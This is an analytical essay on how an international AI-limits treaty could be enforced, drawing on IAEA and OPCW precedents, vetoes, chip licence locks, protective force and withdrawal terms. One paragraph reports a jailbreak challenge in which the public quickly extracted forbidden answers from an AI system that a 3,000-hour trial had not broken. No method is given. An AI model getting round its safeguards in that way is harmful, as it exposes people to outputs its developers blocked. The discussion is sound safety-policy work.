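An inspection agency can report that a state has broken an agreement, but other states have to decide how to respond. The IAEA has no troops and cannot order sanctions. Its main recourse is to report the violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action.

### From a finding to a veto

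When inspectors report a problem, a majority of the IAEA's board can declare that the state is not complying and refer it to the Security Council. Only the Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise force. Nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and no permanent member may vote against.

Suppose an AI agency worked the same way and its inspectors found a forbidden training run in China. China would have one vote on the board and could not stop the referral, but it could veto the penalty. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States could protect itself in the same way, and either country could also withhold its share of the agency's budget.

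Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, such a case would stop earlier, because the accused country could veto even a finding of a violation by the two-member council. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a 15-seat council, where eight votes could establish a violation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions, but its members would have to enforce these measures themselves.

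### Iran

According to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Iranian whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme that Iran ran in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Inspectors had missed it for years, but the response was strong. After the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, which Russia and China voted for. The pressure led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

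Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not seen it since the strikes. They also do not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, although they were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

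*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes also ended the inspections that could have shown what was left. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential.

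The diplomatic response has stalled too. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against. Eight days later they vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, although 11 council members supported it.

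Those sanctions were back in force, at least in Western eyes, because the 2015 deal included a way around the veto. If a party complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia argues that the Council's business with Iran ended when the underlying resolution expired that October. An AI treaty should probably copy the snapback, but the penalties would return only on paper if a country as large as China refused to apply them.

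### Syria, Russia and North Korea

Syria built a nuclear reactor that the IAEA did not know about. Israeli intelligence found it, and Israel bombed it in 2007. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council did nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the Israeli operation as a case where spies found what a state had not declared, and predicts that spies will do the same for AI.

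Members of the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, found a way to keep investigating Syria without the UN Security Council, but not a way to impose penalties stricter than suspending its rights. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but never fully accounted for its stockpile, and investigators concluded that its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW inquiry that had been naming the attackers. The next year, OPCW members voted to let the organisation's own staff name them, a decision Russia could not veto. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, but Wasil notes that stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria.

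Russia's own case began with a failure of detection. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later a Russian-developed nerve agent, Novichok, poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. OPCW laboratories confirmed the poison's identity within weeks, and in 2020 they found a similar agent in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied both attacks. These governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats after Salisbury and imposed sanctions, but nobody requested a challenge inspection in Russia.

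The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. By that November, when Wasil was writing, Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Even establishing the facts is harder when a great power is accused, because other governments have to request the investigation.

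By 1993, IAEA measurements and American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision one day before its three months' notice ran out. It left in January 2003, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. The Security Council took no action that year and first imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. In 2024 Russia vetoed the panel that monitored those sanctions, two years before it did the same for Iran. Other states had a decade's warning, and better instruments would not have helped them act on it.

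### What Wasil and Brundage conclude for AI

Wasil still thinks an AI agency would be useful, because governments need facts they can trust before they can agree on anything else. But he expects compliance to rise and fall with relations between the great powers, so he would not try to delay advanced AI forever. An agreement might give scientists 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build it safely, and they should plan to use whatever time they get.

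Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He argues that such an agency would need access to large data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The real IAEA largely had that reputation and comparable access to nuclear sites. Hardly anyone doubted its main findings, but that did not prevent the bombing.

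Governments did dispute whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors are much worse at establishing a decision than at measuring uranium. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. For AI, he thinks inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest thousand. They might also miss a company quietly disabling a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. An accused government would find it easiest to deny the violations that inspectors struggle to verify.

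He also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. That is plausible, and it suggests that inspections work best as part of a bargain that gives the inspected state something to lose.

### Penalties that could reach Washington or Beijing

| Penalty | Who would have to act | Likely effect on the United States | Likely effect on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling it new chips | Chip-making countries | Large if Taiwan took part, but the suppliers are American partners | Limited, because American controls already restrict sales |
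| Switch off its installed chips | Whoever controls the chips' licences | Large, if it had accepted such chips | The same, except for chips it made without the locks |
| Withhold shared benefits | Other members | Small | Moderate |
| Resume AI development | Its rival alone | Large | Large |
| Attack its data centres | Any state willing to risk war | Large, with a danger of nuclear war | The same |

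A violation could trigger a ban on new chips without a vote. Belfield argues that chip-making countries would have their own reasons to enforce it, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their safety rules. This argument is convincing for a country that imports its chips, such as the United Arab Emirates. It is much less convincing for the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the chips, or for China, which has already lost legal access to many of the best ones. Scher and Thiergart also find it difficult to design shared export controls that would survive one member breaking the deal.

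A sales ban doesn't stop chips that are already installed, so some researchers propose building the penalty into the chips. A chip could need a new digital licence every few weeks and stop working without one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an arrangement in which rival blocs could each disable much of the other's AI computing. Neither would expect to do this often, but a country that was falling behind could threaten it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting a global body revoke the licences of anyone who breaks compute limits.

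This is the only penalty that might work within days and without violence. But it lets a rival, or an international body, switch off a country's computers, and inspectors would also have to watch chip factories to make sure nobody made chips without the lock. Neither government seems likely to accept this before it has had years of experience with milder inspections.

The threat of losing benefits is weaker, especially against the United States, which needs little that others could share. Broader trade sanctions would hurt either the United States or China, but each can retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted rare-earth exports during a trade dispute with Washington.

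### The threat to resume

If one power broke a limit on AI, the other could stop observing that limit without anyone having to vote. The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, saying Russia had broken it, and no international body could have stopped the withdrawal.

The trouble is that the honest state would be restarting the race it had signed the treaty to avoid. In the two-state model from earlier sections, *p* is its chance of winning that race, *W* the value of winning and *D* the cost of a disaster. Let *e* be the amount by which a second racer raises the chance of disaster. If the honest state does nothing, it loses *W*. Resuming is better when:

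2*pW* > *eD*

If *W* is 10, *D* is 100 and the state has an even chance of winning, it resumes racing unless doing so adds more than 10 percentage points to the risk. If the cheat's head start cuts the state's chance of winning to 20%, the state resumes only when its racing adds less than 4 points. The threat to resume is therefore least believable from a government that fears AI most, and a cheat can weaken it further by staying hidden longer. The threat should still deter a government that expects to be caught early.

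### Authorising force

Both draft treaties allow "Protective Actions". If a state has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. It must also limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, the other parties promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as a provocation, and the council reviews it afterwards.

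The attacker decides whether the evidence is credible, so a mistake could start a war. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would not count training a model as an armed attack. Judging by the experience of Iran, bombing one data centre would probably also end inspections at all the others, when outsiders most needed to know where the remaining chips and copies of the model had gone.

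Great powers such as the United States and China might accept the clause, and even welcome it, as a licence to act against smaller countries, expecting never to be targets themselves. But an American president would have to ask the Senate to approve terms that allow Chinese strikes on Virginia under certain conditions and bar the United States from retaliating. It is hard to imagine 67 senators agreeing, or China's leaders accepting the same terms for Inner Mongolia.

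The clause on force would also add little between two nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking the protective action it considers necessary. Each government would keep that option, and know that the other had it too, whether or not the treaty mentioned force. Negotiators could omit the clause or limit it to countries outside the agreement, though those countries would resent it.

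### When limits should end

A state may also want to stop complying for reasons it is willing to give openly. Its scientists might decide that the danger has passed, or a country outside the agreement might be catching up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how comparable treaties handle this, including those on nuclear arms, warships and the ozone layer. None of them defines when its purpose has been achieved and its limits can end. They mostly set terms for leaving early.

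Finke looks for conditions under which an agreement that caps the computing power used in training should raise the cap. A good condition would track the real danger, and all sides could tell when it had been met. These aims conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but those years may bring no progress on safety, and companies could spend the last one preparing to race. An absence of accidents is also fairly easy to check, but the safety of systems under a cap is weak evidence that more powerful ones would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose.

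Tests of safety research address the real question more directly, but they are harder to judge. In one trial that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce forbidden answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the treaty had made passing the first trial the condition for relaxing the cap, governments would have relaxed it for a system that was not secure.

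Finke would therefore postpone the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also give any government that wants to race a reason to reject every proposal and wait for the cap to end.

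### Why a state needs a way out

Finke would let a state leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He argues that a treaty with too little freedom to leave makes violations more likely. If the treaty makes leaving very difficult, a government that changes its mind about AI is better off cheating. Leaving openly, by contrast, warns its rivals and gives them time to persuade it to stay.

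The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty sets harsh terms for withdrawal. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy all its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states may still attack it afterwards if it seems to be building superintelligence. If followed, these terms would stop a state from using the treaty to accumulate chips and then leaving with them. But no great power that had decided to race would follow them. It would keep the chips, expel the inspectors and dispute the legal position later, as North Korea did.

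An example shows what a notice period can and cannot do. Two equal powers each have 50,000 H100-equivalent chips in monitored data centres. Each needs four weeks to prepare them for a large training run and ten weeks to carry it out. If one power leaves or is caught cheating, the other takes six weeks to decide to resume training. During the notice period, both are allowed to prepare but not to train.

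| How the first state resumes | It finishes | Its rival finishes | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives 17 weeks' notice and waits | Week 27 | Week 27 | None |
| It expels the inspectors and starts at once | Week 14 | Week 20 | 6 weeks |
| It starts in secret and is caught in week 8 | Week 14 | Week 28 | 14 weeks |

Any notice longer than ten weeks is enough here, because the rival can decide and prepare before training becomes legal. Even four months would be too short if the rival first had to build a data centre. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, but the rival would also need six weeks to decide before building. It would finish in week 33, six weeks late.

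The second row is more worrying, since a written notice period does nothing if a state ignores it. Physical obstacles would still slow that state down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, even though this means a shorter warning.

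### Whether detection is enough

Some supporters of inspection think an agency does not need to punish anyone. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect an important violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. On this view, the Security Council veto hardly matters. The United States and the Soviet Union never expected the Council to enforce their missile treaties, and each relied instead on its own ability to build more missiles.

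The 2015 deal with Iran applied the same idea. It kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to negotiate or act if Iran broke the limits. Brundage would like AI agreements to provide a similar margin, but he warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, while others might take months. Nobody knows yet how long they would take. It is easier to provide that margin for a large training run, which takes weeks.

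Governments also respond slowly. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. That delay was tolerable because a few extra missiles did not change the balance between the two countries. In the example above, a government that learned of a secret run in week 8 would have six weeks before the run finished. It would spend some of that time checking whether the inspectors were right, while the accused state offered an innocent explanation.

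A lead of a few weeks might not be decisive. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that lead has not been decisive so far. But if AI comes to do most of the research behind new models, a few weeks could matter much more. Governments could save time by agreeing on penalties and setting aside a reserve of chips in advance.

Detection also helps more when a government mainly fears that its rival will win than when it fears that nobody will be able to control the finished system. In the first case, an early warning lets the government catch up, and that prospect may be enough to deter both sides from cheating. In the second, catching up only adds another dangerous project, and the warning helps only if somebody can still persuade or force the rival to stop.
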